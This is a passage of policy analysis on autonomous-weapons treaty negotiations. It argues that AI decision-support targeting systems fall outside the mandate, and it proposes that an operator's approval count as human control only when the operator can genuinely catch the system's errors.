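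### Systems the talks leave out

The new mandate concerns autonomous weapons, so decision-support systems remain largely outside it. A treaty based on the GGE's characterisation of autonomous weapons would not have governed the target lists in Gaza or the strike on the school in Minab, because people reportedly approved the attacks in both cases. The General Assembly's separate discussions cover decision-support systems but have no mandate to negotiate rules.

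If a treaty strictly limits autonomous weapons but ignores decision support, armies could have an incentive to evade the limits by adding an approval button and telling an operator to press it every ten seconds. Negotiators could prevent this without regulating all military software by counting an approval as human intervention only if the operator had a real chance to find the system's mistakes.
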